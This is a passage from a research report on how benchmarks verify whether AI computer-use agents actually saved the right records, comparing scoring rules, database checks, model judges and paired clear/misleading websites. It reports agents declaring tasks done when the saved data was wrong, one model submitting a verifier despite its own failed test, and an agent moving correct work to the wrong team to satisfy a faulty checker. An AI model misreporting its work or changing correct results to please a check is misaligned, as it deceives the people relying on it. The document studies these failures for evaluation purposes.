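| **P** | the set of required changes; p is one of them |
| **w_p** | the weight of required change p |
| **ρ_p** (rho) | how much of required change p the agent made, from 0 to 1 |
| **N** | the set of protection rules; n is one of them |
| **λ_n** (lambda) | the penalty for breaking rule n, which is larger for more serious damage |
| **clip** | turns a negative result into 0 and a result above 1 into 1 |

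The fraction is the weighted share of the required work that the agent did. It can't exceed 1, so any penalty brings the score below 1. A run passes only with a score of 1.

An agent gets no credit for leaving protected data alone, because otherwise an agent that did nothing could earn a respectable score.

Some requirements cover a set of records, such as marking five unread invoice emails as read. An agent that marks four of them gets ρ = 4/5 for this requirement and fails the task. To calculate ρ, the program treats each email as a slot and looks for a different change to fill it.

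This is stricter than counting. Suppose the bookkeeper asks for three new company customers: Northgate Tools, Harbour Foods and Elm Books. The agent creates Northgate Tools twice and Harbour Foods once. This would pass a count, since there are three new customers. But the second Northgate Tools can't fill the slot for Elm Books, so the agent has filled only two of the three slots and ρ is 2/3. The order in which the agent created the customers doesn't affect ρ.

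Sometimes a change fits more than one slot. For example, a task might require one invoice for exactly $500 and another for any amount between $400 and $600, and the agent creates invoices for $500 and $450. A poorly written program might put the $500 invoice in the flexible slot, leaving the $450 invoice with a slot it doesn't fit. Yin and colleagues avoid this by using maximum bipartite matching, a standard method that fills as many slots as possible, which in this case is both.

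### Scoring the wrong customer

A specification for the bookkeeper's task might look like this, with an invented penalty:

```
required:
  a new customer with
    type     equal to "company"
    company  equal to "Northgate Tools"
    email    anything

protected:
  all other customers: no additions, changes or deletions
  (penalty 0.2)
```

The agent's record has the right company name but the wrong type. A requirement for a single record earns no partial credit, so ρ = 0. The new individual also breaks the protection rule, so the result is 0 − 0.2 = −0.2, which clip raises to 0.

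The weights matter when the task has more than one requirement. Suppose the bookkeeper also asks for a reminder to call Northgate Tools, and the specification gives the customer a weight of 3 and the reminder a weight of 1.

| Saved by the end of the run | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| **Person only** | 0/4 − 0.2 | 0 |
| **Person and reminder** | 1/4 − 0.2 | 0.05 |
| **Person, company and reminder** | 4/4 − 0.2 | 0.8 |
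| **Company and reminder** | 4/4 | 1 |

In the third row, the agent detected its mistake and created the company record but did not delete the person record. It did everything the bookkeeper asked for, but the run still fails because of the extra customer record. If the agent had deleted it, the run would be in the fourth row, with a full score.

The partial scores depend heavily on the weights. With a weight of 1 for the customer and 3 for the reminder, the second row would score 0.55 instead of 0.05, although the bookkeeper would still have no company customer. Changing the weights can't turn a failed run into a pass, so the pass rate is safer for comparing agents.

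### Four checks on the same record

Many simpler checks would accept the wrong customer. This table compares four of them on five possible outcomes, assuming that the agent reports completion every time:

| Saved state | Completion report | Exactly one new customer | Text search for "Northgate Tools" | New customer with the right type and name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Northgate Tools as a company** | pass | pass | pass | pass |
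| **Maria Keller as a person, with Northgate Tools as a detail** | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| **Nothing** | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| **A company called Northgate Trading** | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| **Northgate Tools as a company, twice** | pass | fail | pass | pass |

Only the check on type and name rejects the person. Programmers call such a check a predicate, a condition that a record either satisfies or doesn't.

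Adding more of the weaker checks wouldn't help. In the earlier example of 100 runs, the agent saved nothing in 10, a person in 27 and the right company in 63. The success rate would be 100% if measured by the completion report. It would be 90% if measured by the count, the text search or all three checks together, because they all accept the same 27 wrong records. The predicate gives the correct figure, 63%.

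The text search in the table covers every field of the customer record. Searching only the display name, as was apparently done in the BigCapital case, might reject Maria Keller but wouldn't check the type.

The predicate also has to test both conditions on the same record. Suppose a program checks separately whether there is a customer of type "company" and whether there is a customer with "Northgate Tools" in the company field. If the bookkeeper already has other companies on file, both checks succeed and the wrong record passes.

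Even a correct predicate misses the duplicate in the last row, because it only checks whether a suitable customer exists. Yin and colleagues' rule can catch the duplicate by checking the protected data, if the specification forbids extra customers.

### What other benchmarks would catch

In ComponentBench, Guan and colleagues use a program in the page to read the current state of the control, rather than checking a database. They count a choice only once the agent has committed it, and for each task they list near misses that the program must reject. For example, when the agent has to filter one of three similar tables, the other two must stay unfiltered.

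On the customer form, a check like this would catch an agent that picked the wrong display name or forgot to save. It would miss an error caused by a rule that exists only on the server. If the task was to fill in the boxes and the server then saved the customer as a person, every box would still contain the requested value and the run would pass.

Mo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *EntWorld*, check tasks in six business programs by querying the database in SQL, the usual language for such queries. For the bookkeeper's task, the query could be:

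```
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM customers
WHERE type = 'company'
  AND company = 'Northgate Tools'
```

The query returns 1 for the right record and 0 for the wrong one. Without the condition on `type`, it returns 1 for both, so a check that reads the database can still be no better than a text search.

Mo and colleagues generate their tasks and queries from the structure of each program's database, which should help because the structure includes any column that stores the type. They also run each query before adding the task to the benchmark, and undo any changes the query makes. But a query checks only the records it selects, so the one above would still return 1 if the agent had also deleted ten other customers.

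It is unclear how much of EntWorld tests the creation of records. Mo and colleagues describe tasks that create, update and delete records, and they reset the program after each such task. But in their conclusion they list "write operations beyond SELECT queries", which only read data, as future work. Their work shows how to check saved data more clearly than it shows how often agents save the wrong thing.

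Comparing the whole database before and after the run can catch errors that a narrow query misses. *LegacyWorld* (Reintjes, Chand and colleagues, 2026) does this for several tasks in DSWin, a program for dental practices, and accepts only the intended changes to the intended records. In one run, the agent had to add a new patient. It reported success and returned a plausible patient record, but the insurance number in the database was 4212505 instead of 1234567890. A search for the patient's name would probably have missed the error. The same kind of comparison would also reject a customer saved with the wrong type.

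LegacyWorld's checks vary across its 28 tasks, though. When the agent registers a patient in another program, Open Clinic, the test mainly checks the record number that the agent returns. A correct number is weaker evidence that the rest of the record is correct.

Reintjes and colleagues also compare the saved state with the agent's report. They call a run an "invalid success" if the agent reports success but the data or the answer it returns is wrong. This is nearly the same as a false completion. A "valid failure" is a run in which the agent doesn't finish but leaves the data in an acceptable state, usually unchanged. These are the results with instructions written by experts, converted from percentages into numbers of tasks:

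| Agent | Valid success | Invalid success | Valid failure | Invalid failure | False-completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 22 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 12% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 21 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 16% |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 20 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 17% |
| **Kimi K2.5** | 12 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 40% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Computer Use** | 2 | 0 | 24 | 2 | 0 of 2 |
| **GPT-5.4** | 1 | 0 | 27 | 0 | 0 of 1 |

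Each agent attempted each task once, so a difference of one or two tasks means little. The models are also several generations old.

Reintjes and colleagues add valid successes and valid failures to get the share of runs that leave the data in an acceptable state, which they call atomicity. GPT-5.4 scored 100% but completed only one task. An agent that never touched the program would also score close to 100%. Yin and colleagues' rule would give that agent 0 on any task that requires a change. Atomicity is useful to someone worried about damage to medical records, but it has to be read alongside the number of completed tasks.

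All these checks depend on someone knowing which values to expect. With an ambiguous form, the person who writes the specification may not realise that the form sets a type. Liu and colleagues partly solve this in OfficePrism by running a reference sequence of tool calls on a fresh copy of the database and comparing the result with the database the agent leaves behind. If the reference creates a company and the agent creates a person, the two databases differ in the `type` column, even if nobody thought to test that column.

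The method works only if the reference creates the right record. It must also allow for different wording, because two good descriptions of the same incident rarely match word for word. Liu and colleagues ignore differences in 24 free-text fields during the comparison and have a language model judge the text separately.

They are strict about the kind of value in a field, however. This is how they caught the agent that tried to turn off an automatic reply by storing the text "False" instead of the boolean value. The outcome depends on how a program compares the two:

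```
compare the values as stored:      boolean False, text "False"   different
convert both to text, then compare:  "False", "False"            the same
```

The second method would have passed the run even though the automatic reply was still on. Yin and colleagues use a more lenient equality test, which accepts a number stored as text. That is sensible for a price, but a test that was equally lenient with booleans would miss this error.

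OfficePrism results also give a rough idea of how many errors show up only in the data. Liu and colleagues count a task as passed only if the database is correct and a language-model judge approves the interaction after reading it. In the best-scoring set-up, which used Kimi K3, the judge gave an average score of 85.5%, but only 76.4% of tasks passed both checks. So in about 9% of tasks, the interaction looked right but the data were wrong. This figure is approximate because the judge can award partial credit.

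Li and colleagues combine their checks by multiplying them. Each check gives 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails:

```
V = c_1 × c_2 × ... × c_m
```

Here V is the verdict and c_1 to c_m are the m individual checks. For the bookkeeper's run with the reminder, the checks might be a company customer with the right name (0), no unwanted changes to other customers (0), and a reminder (1). The product is 0. The run that left both a company and a stray person would also get 0, instead of the 0.8 it earned under the weighted rule. That run fails under both rules, but a developer who looked only at V wouldn't know how close the agent had come to passing.

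Li and colleagues also check the agent's final reply on 30 of the 507 tasks, in some cases to see whether it matches what the agent did. They judge the other tasks only by the saved data, so an agent that saved the right data but gave a misleading report would pass.

They also sorted the failed attempts by cause. In one category, the agent changed a record but didn't meet the task's requirements, for example by updating the wrong record or setting the wrong status. This category made up 27.8% of o3-pro's failures and 2.0% of Claude Opus 5's. Given the overall failure rates, these failures were about 22% of all of o3-pro's attempts and 0.7% of Claude Opus 5's.

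These figures probably understate the problem, because each failed attempt got only one label and most went into a broad category for tool problems. The agents also called tools directly instead of filling in web forms. A tool for creating customers might well have a "type" parameter, which would make the choice much harder to overlook.

This is how each design would treat the bookkeeper's wrong record:

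| Benchmark researchers | What they compare | Catches a company saved as a person? | Catches damage to other records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guan and colleagues | controls on the page with the requested state | only if the requested state includes the type | no |
| Mo and colleagues | rows in the database with a query | if the query tests the type | only if a query covers them |
| Reintjes and colleagues, DSWin tasks | the database before and after the run | yes | yes, in the data they monitor |
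| Yin and colleagues | the changes with a specification | if the specification tests the type | yes, in the protected data |
| Liu and colleagues | the final database with a reference run | yes, if the reference is right | yes |
| Li and colleagues | the final data with a list of checks | if a check tests the type | if a check covers them |

### Websites with closed databases

None of the database checks work on someone else's website. For example, a researcher can't read an airline's database or let an agent buy 50 real tickets as a test.

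*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 144 live websites by checking what they try to submit. Its 153 tasks include placing orders, booking appointments and applying for jobs. For each task, a person worked through the website and identified the request that would complete the task, such as the one the browser sends after a click on "Place order". During the agent's run, a browser extension and a monitoring program watch for that request, record its contents and block it before it reaches the website. They let all other requests through.

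A language model then judges whether the run passed. Its input is the task, recordings of the agent's run and a person's run, and the blocked request. The agent can still pass if it takes a different route or uses different wording, as long as the request has equivalent values. The model's judgments matched a human reviewer's on 93% of one agent's runs and 85% of another's.

This set-up easily detects an agent that never submits the form. If the browser didn't send the final request, the agent didn't place the order, whatever it reported. For six of the eight models, many failed runs stopped at the last confirmation step. The best model at the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6, passed 33.3% of the tasks.

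A wrong entity type is harder to detect, because the answer depends on where the application sets it. If a script on the page sets the type, the request includes `type=individual`, and anyone who compares it with a correct request can see the mistake. But if the server works out the type from the filled boxes, the two requests might be:

```
person's request:  company=Northgate+Tools
agent's request:   last_name=Keller&company=Northgate+Tools
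```

The only difference is that the agent's request includes the contact's name. Neither the judge nor the agent knows the server's rule. Since the bookkeeper mentioned Maria Keller, the judge could easily conclude that the agent had been slightly more thorough.

The person's request may not be a reliable guide either, because Zhang and colleagues block it too, so nobody sees what the website would have saved. If the person also entered the contact's name, the reference would contain the same mistake, and every agent that repeated it would pass. The reviewers at Citibank had this problem because they all had the same wrong belief about what the boxes did.

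Blocking the request also hides how the server would have handled it. The server might have rejected the values, replaced one with a default, or merged the new customer with an existing one. The method also requires a single final request to block. Zhang and colleagues exclude tasks that involve several irreversible changes, which could rule out forms that save each field as the user fills it in.

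A tester can learn what a closed application stores only by letting it save something. This is reasonable for a customer record in a trial account, but not for an airline ticket. The tester can then open the record, filter the customer list to show only companies, or export the list if the application allows it. If Northgate Tools disappears when the filter is on, the application has probably saved it as a person.

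Some applications may not display the type anywhere. The tester can then check it without looking in the database, by trying something that only one type of customer allows. In Salesforce, for example, a business account can have a parent company but a person account cannot. If the application does not allow Northgate Tools to be placed under a parent company, that is good evidence that it was saved as the wrong type.

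## Where automatic checks pass wrong records or reject right ones

A verifier can pass a run that saved the wrong record, a false acceptance that hides a silent failure. It can also fail a run that saved the right record, a false rejection that reports a silent failure that did not occur.

Take the invented 100 runs in which the agent reported completion 84 times and was wrong in 24 of those. The true false-completion rate is 29%, but a faulty verifier could report something else:

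| Verifier | Wrong runs it fails | Right runs it fails | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Perfect** | 24 | 0 | 29% |
| **Accepts a quarter of wrong runs** | 18 | 0 | 21% |
| **Rejects a tenth of right runs** | 24 | 6 | 36% |
| **Does both** | 18 | 6 | 29% |

The last verifier gets the right rate only because its errors happen to cancel out. It passes six real failures and rejects six successes, so a developer who studied the 24 failures it reported would waste a quarter of the effort on successes.

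In general, if f is the true rate, a is the share of wrong runs the verifier accepts, and r is the share of right runs it rejects:

```
measured rate = f × (1 − a) + (1 − f) × r
```

When an agent makes very few errors, most of its reported failures are correct records that the verifier rejected. Suppose the agent gets 2% of records wrong, and the verifier passes 25% of the wrong records and rejects 5% of the correct ones. The measured failure rate is then 6.4%, and about three quarters of the reported failures are the verifier's mistakes.

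Anyone who knows a and r can solve the formula for f, but average values of a and r are unsuitable for an ambiguous form. For example, a verifier that checks names but ignores types might accept only 5% of all wrong runs, yet accept every run in which an agent saved a company as a person.

### Near-misses and runs that do nothing

Measuring false acceptance takes a supply of wrong runs, and an easy way to get them is to damage right ones. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, did this to test the official verifiers of several benchmarks before building a system that writes new ones. They started with a task's reference solution, a list of actions. Removing one action, or moving one value to a neighbouring one, gives a near-miss, which the verifier should fail. Adding something harmless, such as an extra search, gives an equivalent, which it should pass. For the bookkeeper's task,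 the set might be:

```
reference    create company "Northgate Tools"               pass
equivalent   search for it first, then create it            pass
near-miss    create it with the type "individual"           fail
near-miss    leave out the email address                    fail
no-op        do nothing                                     fail
```

A verifier that passes the third line doesn't test the type. Whoever wrote the verifier can find this out in minutes, without running an agent.

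The researchers ran such sets on 146 airline and banking tasks from τ²-bench, which simulates customer-service conversations. Depending on the task, the benchmark's official verifier can compare the final database with the reference database, look for expected actions, and search the agent's messages for required information.

On 89 tasks the verifier made no mistakes. On another 33 it rejected the no-op but passed at least one near-miss, and on those tasks it caught an average of 53% of the near-misses. Across all 122 tasks in these two groups, it caught an average of about 87%. The verifier never rejected an equivalent.

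On the other 24 tasks, all from the airline, the reference solution changes nothing in the database. This could happen, for example, if the right response was to refuse a refund. An agent that never replied to the customer would leave the same database as one that refused correctly, so the comparison passes both. On 23 of these tasks, the score depends only on this comparison, so an agent that does nothing gets full marks.

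A bookkeeping task could have the same flaw. If the bookkeeper asks the agent to add Northgate Tools unless it is already on file, and it is, an agent that does nothing will pass. The specification would also need to include a check that the agent told the bookkeeper it was already on file.

### Verifiers written by models

Writing a verifier by hand for every task is slow, so researchers increasingly ask models to do it. Those verifiers tend to reject valid solutions more often than they accept invalid ones. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write verifiers for 222 tasks and tested the verifiers on 4,993 hidden cases. Depending on the model, the verifiers accepted 21% to 70% of the valid solutions and rejected 79% to 96% of the invalid ones.

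Most of the false rejections in the analysed records came from verifiers that rejected every case. Such a verifier makes no mistakes on wrong runs. In one banking task, GPT-6 Astra wrote a verifier whose list of permitted tools left out a harmless query, and the verifier rejected all nine valid solutions because they used that query. The model had tested the verifier, but its own sample solution also left out the query, so the test couldn't reveal the omission. The model's only test of a supposedly valid solution had failed because it ran out of attempts to execute the solution, but it submitted the verifier anyway.

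A verifier that works today can also fail when the application's data change. *AgentProofBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with tasks in four web services, including the issue tracker Linear and the file-storage service Box. Its test cases include "typed faults", which are successful results altered to break one known requirement and which a verifier must reject. "Typed" refers to the kind of requirement, such as an identity or a value. The test cases also include legal alternatives, which are different results that the instruction permits and a verifier must accept.

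For the transfer test, the researchers kept the instruction and the verifier fixed but changed the starting data so that the right answer was different. One instruction said to assign a garden plot to Rashida and keep its initial status. That status was "Active" when DeepSeek Pro wrote its two verifiers and "Dormant" in the changed data. One of the verifiers had stored "Active" instead of reading the initial status, so it rejected agents that correctly left the plot dormant and accepted one that wrongly made it active.

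DeepSeek Flash and DeepSeek Pro each wrote 96 verifiers for 48 tasks:

| Verifiers that were right on every case | Flash | Pro |
|---|---|---|
| **With the original data** | 89 of 96 | 83 of 96 |
| **Of those, still right after the change** | 83 of 89 | 80 of 83 |
| **Right after the change, including on a replay of the old answer** | 82 of 96 | 79 of 96 |

The verifiers transferred well, and most of those that failed the last test had been faulty from the start. But these verifiers could read the services' data through an API, and one that had to work from a web page would probably do worse.

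Of the 149 false rejections that Ning and colleagues traced, 109 came from how the verifier represented a value or an identifier, and only nine came from a requirement that the agent preserve something the instruction hadn't mentioned.

False rejection does more harm when an agent acts on it. In one run, an agent had correctly assigned some issues to the current Backend team, but the verifier was checking for the old team and rejected the work. The agent was told only that its work had not been accepted, and it moved two issues to the old team. The verifier then passed the result. Across 88 runs, verifiers in this role caused agents to replace correct work with incorrect work three times and withheld 17 results, 13 of which were correct.

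### Right runs that benchmarks reject

Official verifiers also reject correct runs. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, the July 2026 audit of 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures, found that 23 of the verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 cases (10.7%), the agent had completed the task but the evaluator rejected the run. In the other seven (4.7%), the task was broken, so no agent could have succeeded. Another five runs were unclear.

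| Benchmark | What its evaluator checks | Failures audited | Evaluator errors | Broken tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OSWorld** | the computer's final state | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| **WebArena** | answers, addresses and page contents | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| **VisualWebArena** | the same, plus images | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| **WorkArena** | records and fields in ServiceNow | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| **AssistantBench** | answers found on the open web | 23 | 0 | 5 |

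One OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery. In WebArena, an agent correctly listed five book recommendations but failed because the evaluator's text matching was too strict.

WorkArena is the closest of the five to the customer form because its evaluator checks fields in business records. The audit found no errors in its 24 WorkArena cases, which is mildly encouraging, but an evaluator that was wrong in 10% of its failure verdicts would still show no errors in about 8% of samples that size.

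The 15.3% is also uncertain. Two models and two groups of people each reviewed 104 of the runs, including all those on which the models disagreed, and the share they called wrong ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%. Without screenshots, one model found 8 evaluator errors instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10.

These percentages are shares of failed runs, whereas r in the formula is a share of correct runs. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) ran agents built on GPT-5.5 on 165 web tasks in four set-ups and reviewed the failures by hand. In each set-up they found 9 to 14 successes that the evaluator had missed, which raised the success rate by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. These missed successes were 8% to 11% of the recorded failures, close to the July audit's 10.7%, but 15.5% to 24.6% of the successes. If r were 20%, the measured false-completion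 rate for the invented runs would be 43% instead of 29%.

Some of the missed successes were correct answers in the wrong format, and others were correct changes to the website that the final rule did not detect. Neither error is likely when a verifier reads a customer's type from a database.

Both audits reviewed only runs marked as failures, so neither could find a false acceptance, such as a run that passed even though the agent had saved a company as a person.

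### Judges that see what the agent saw

When a task has no verifier, researchers often show a model the screenshots of a run and ask it whether the agent succeeded. If the form is ambiguous, the model judging the run has much the same evidence as the agent had.

In the BigCapital run, the agent took the label "Elena Vasquez (Arcturus Digital)" and a correct balance as confirmation, and a judge reading the same report could easily do the same. If the judge also read the agent's notes, it would see the agent's statement that it had created the customer Arcturus Digital. This is a prediction, since nobody has published a judge's verdict on this run, but the general weakness of such judges is well documented.

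AgentRewardBench, a 2025 collection of 1,302 runs labelled by experts, is the best-known early test of model judges. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that no judge in that test had a precision above 70%, meaning that at least 30% of the runs each judge called successful had failed. Rosset and colleagues also examined 30 runs that the experts had labelled as successes and judged 8 of them failures under the paper's guidelines.

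They then compared several judges' verdicts with human labels on 140 web runs. WebVoyager and WebJudge are existing judges. The Universal Verifier is their own, and it first writes a list of criteria, then picks the most relevant screenshots for each one. The last column applies each judge's error rates to the invented runs, where the true false-completion rate is 29%.

| Judge | Failures accepted | Successes rejected | Rate it would report |
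|---|---|---|---|
| **WebVoyager, GPT-4o** | 45% | 24% | 33% |
| **WebVoyager, GPT-5.2** | 10% | 44% | 57% |
| **WebJudge, o4-mini** | 22% | 33% | 46% |
| **WebJudge, GPT-5.2** | 7% | 57% | 67% |
| **Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2** | 1% | 32% | 51% |

The judge that accepts the most failures gives the closest estimate of the true failure rate, because its false acceptances and false rejections nearly cancel. The Universal Verifier is much better at rejecting failures but would overstate the failure rate by 22 points. Because it rarely accepts failures, it is more useful for choosing successful runs to train on than for estimating how often agents fail silently. Running the two older judges on a newer model mainly made them stricter and did less to improve their accuracy.

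A judge can also inspect the machine after the run, by opening files or querying databases as well as looking at the screen. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared such a judge with an ordinary one, using Gemini 3 Flash for both and taking each benchmark's own evaluator as correct. The ordinary judge accepted 15.4% of failed runs on phone tasks (AndroidWorld), 27.9% on desktop tasks (OSWorld) and 24.8% on scientific software (ScienceBoard). The judge that inspected the machine accepted 7.7%, 13.9% and 5.4%. But it left between 18% and 30% of runs undecided, and the researchers counted those as rejections, which lowers its false-acceptance rate.

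On the phone tasks, letting the judge read stored data as well as inspect the screen helped it decide more cases but didn't reduce false acceptances, so reading stored data may not explain the improvement. Sun and colleagues also have a rule that the agent's claims can suggest where to look but never prove that a requirement is met. This would stop a judge from relying on the agent's notes in the BigCapital run. It wouldn't help if the judge had only a recording and never checked the customer's type, because the rule accepts a screenshot taken after the save as proof, and "Northgate Tools" would be in the customer list whichever type was saved.

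A judge may do better than the agent just by rereading the whole run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that 72% of failed runs contained something that contradicted the error before the run failed, and that in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The BigCapital run had a clue of this kind, a dropdown that offered two versions of a person's name and no company. To use it, a judge would have to know that the display name mattered, which the agent didn't know.

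### Records reported as missing

Researchers can misread the cause of a failure even when the verifier is right to fail the run. Shi and colleagues sorted the failed checks in SaaS-Bench and found that the largest category was "Entity Missing", in which the expected record, file or ticket does not exist. Wrong values and wrong statuses were less common. They concluded that the main bottleneck is planning and navigation, because agents "often fail to reach or attempt the required operation at all".

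This doesn't follow when the verifier looks a record up by name. All of these runs would get the same result:

| What the agent did | Lookup for "Northgate Tools" |
|---|---|
| **Never opened the customer form** | not found |
| **Filled in the form but never saved it** | not found |
| **Saved a company called "Northgate Tool"** | not found |
| **Saved a person called Maria Keller** | not found |

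Only the first is clearly a failure of planning or navigation. In the last, the agent reached the right form, filled it in and saved it, but misunderstood the form.

In Claude Opus 4.6's run of the BigCapital task, four of the six checks reported as "not found" were for the customer, invoices and payment that the agent had saved under Elena Vasquez's name. In the other models' runs too, the same customer check failed whether the customer was wrong or missing.

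Choosing one wrong customer can therefore add several entries to the "missing" category, the same number as never reaching the form. The published totals don't distinguish these two errors. Shi and colleagues don't state how they classified these particular checks, so some may be in another category, and one task isn't enough to estimate the share of such cases across 106 tasks. Planning and navigation errors could still explain most of the missing records.

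The data to settle it may already exist, because Shi and colleagues recorded the actions and final application states of every run. For each record reported as missing, someone could use the before-and-after comparison described earlier to list what the agent had added to the same table. If the agent had added nothing, the action log would show whether it had opened the form and clicked Save. If it had added a record, the fields would show whether the name, the type or both were wrong.

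Searching every field for the intended name would also help. A new person record with "Arcturus Digital" in the company field is strong evidence that the agent misunderstood the form, while a new company record with a misspelled name suggests a typing error.

If many of the missing records were actually misfiled, better planning would help less than Shi and colleagues expect, and clearer forms would help more.

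### When the instruction allows both records

Sometimes the verifier tests the type, the database is correct, and the record still isn't clearly wrong, because the instruction allows more than one reading. Small changes to the bookkeeper's wording are enough:

| Instruction | Company record | Person record |
|---|---|---|
| **"Add the company Northgate Tools as a customer. The contact is Maria Keller."** | right | wrong |
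| **"Add Maria Keller from Northgate Tools as a customer."** | defensible | defensible |
| **"Add Maria Keller as a private customer. She works at Northgate Tools."** | wrong | right |

With the second wording, an agent could reasonably choose the person, but a specification that requires a company would mark that choice as a failure. Suppose 20 of 100 tasks use this wording. An agent gets the other 80 right, picks the person in half of these 20, and reports completion in all 100. The measured false-completion rate would be 10%, even though every record fits its instruction.

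Benchmark designers try to remove tasks whose verifiers check for things the instructions don't specify. For SaaS-Bench, reviewers asked whether the task description clearly supported every value the verifier checks, and whether ambiguous wording could have caused a failure. Ning and colleagues dropped three tasks after finding that their verifiers enforced distinctions the instructions never stated, such as whether a phrase was part of an event's title or named an attendee. They also had GPT-6 Astra judge 195 results without seeing the official verdicts. It agreed on 191, disagreed on one and couldn't decide on three. In the one disagreement, a run had created the requested issue but also left an extra, unused label. The official rule forbids this, but GPT-6 Astra considered it acceptable.

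Rosset and colleagues are more forgiving and ask whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. They focus on the user's main intent, so if someone asks for a restaurant table through one booking website, they assume a booking through another is fine unless the user has said otherwise. This approach suits errands better than bookkeeping. An inexperienced judge might decide that the bookkeeper's main intent was to get Northgate Tools into the system, and so accept the person record. A bookkeeper who needs to invoice the company would not accept it.

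A better test is to have two people who know the work read the instruction, without seeing the form or the agent's run, and write down what kind of record they expect. If both write "company", a person record is an error, however misleading the form was. If they disagree, the designer can rewrite the instruction or accept both records. Leaving the task unchanged would mix the ability to resolve an unclear instruction with the ability to handle a misleading form. An agent can resolve an unclear instruction by asking the bookkeeper, but the bookkeeper may not know how the form decides what to save.

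## Comparing agents on clear and misleading versions of the same page

Even with a clear instruction and a sound verifier, the failure rate on one form doesn't show how many of the failures the form caused. An agent that saves the wrong kind of customer in 40% of runs might fail just as often on any form, because the task is long or the model is weak.

Comparing two unrelated forms doesn't settle the question either. In *WebSuite*, Li and Waldo (2024) made an early attempt to trace web agents' failures to particular types of action, such as clicking an item or filling in a form. They ran two agents eight times on each of a set of short tasks. One agent, natbot, always succeeded at typing into a single text box and at choosing from a dropdown, but it completed a basic form in only two of eight runs. It completed a different basic form, in a test shop, in all eight. The two forms and their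 instructions differed in several ways, so it's unclear which difference mattered.

WebSuite also has an early example of an agent putting a correct value in the wrong field. When asked to show orders from the USA, natbot filtered the customers' names for "USA" instead of their countries. Li and Waldo's list of actions includes reviewing a form for correctness, which might catch such a mistake, but they had not yet written a task for it.

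A paired test avoids the problem of comparing unrelated forms by changing only one feature of the page. The agent gets the same instruction, starting data and success criterion for both versions. The task's underlying difficulty is the same in both, so it cancels out when the researcher subtracts one result from the other.

Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, applied this logic to tools that agents call directly, and defined when an interface leaves an agent unable to choose correctly:

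```
Γ(h) = Γ(h')     and     A(h) ∩ A(h') = ∅
```

Here h and h' are two possible histories, Γ is what the agent can observe after each one, and A is the set of safe next actions. The agent observes the same thing after both histories, but no action is safe after both.

Suppose the bookkeeper's agent has just clicked Save. The application may have stored a company, in which case the agent should finish, or a person, in which case it should correct the record. If no page in the application displays the type, even a perfect agent can only guess which was stored. If the record's page displays it, opening that page is a safe next step in either case, and Wang's condition no longer holds. A fair test of agents needs a misleading form in an application that lets the agent check which type was stored.

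### BreakingWeb's 519 pairs

BreakingWeb, a benchmark by Yin and colleagues, has 519 tasks on seven websites that imitate services such as Gmail, Amazon and Booking. An agent attempts each task once on the ordinary website and once after the researchers have altered it.

Each alteration had to meet five rules. The same seed always had to produce the same alteration. The agent had to be able to detect the alteration from the page, the server's response or the saved values. A competent user had to be able to get around it with a few extra actions. It had to call mainly for one kind of behaviour, such as waiting or checking a result. It also had to resemble a fault that real users meet, such as a slow network.

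An alteration can act on any of four layers of the website, and some tasks combine two or three:

| Layer | Example | Number of changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Content, before the page loads** | near-identical copies of the right product | 361 |
| **Data on the server** | scrambled dates | 102 |
| **Network traffic** | a false report of success | 360 |
| **Page in the browser** | a click that does nothing | 39 |

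The main experiment used six agents that read the page as text:

| Agent | Passed, ordinary website | Passed, altered website | Drop in points | False-completion rate, altered website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 72.1% | 44.5% | 27.6 | 54% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 63.2% | 42.6% | 20.6 | 57% |
| **GPT-5.4** | 61.3% | 35.1% | 26.2 | 65% |
| **Claude Opus 4.7** | 54.5% | 31.6% | 22.9 | 55% |
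| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 50.3% | 28.1% | 22.2 | 58% |
| **GPT-5.4 mini** | 33.1% | 15.2% | 17.9 | 85% |

Agents scored an average of 22.9 points lower on the misleading website than on the ordinary one. GPT-5.4 mini had the smallest drop, but only because its score was lower to begin with. On the misleading website, it failed 68% of the tasks it had solved on the ordinary one, compared with 42% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

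The false-completion rates cover only the altered websites, so they don't measure the effect of the alterations. The four Gemini and GPT agents declared almost every altered run finished. If they did the same on the ordinary websites, their false-completion rates there would be about 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 37% for Gemini 3 Flash, 39% for GPT-5.4 and 67% for GPT-5.4 mini. The alterations would then account for roughly 18 to 26 percentage points of each agent's rate on the altered websites, and the rest would be failures that the agent would have had anyway.

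The full set of pairs for Gemini 3.1 Pro, worked out from the published percentages, shows how the drop arises:

| | Passed, altered | Failed, altered |
|---|---|---|
| **Passed, ordinary** | 218 | 156 |
| **Failed, ordinary** | 13 | 132 |

The drop is 156 − 13 = 143 tasks, or 27.6% of 519. The agent solved the 13 tasks in the bottom left only when the website was harder to use, probably by chance, because each agent had one run per version and results vary between runs. Chance must also account for some of the 156 losses, so the claim that agents fail nearly half of the tasks they can solve is somewhat overstated. The net drop doesn't have this bias, because luck affects both versions equally.

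The drop also persisted when Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment. Over three rounds on the same 140 tasks, it averaged 27.1 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 27.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and varied by only one to three points between rounds.

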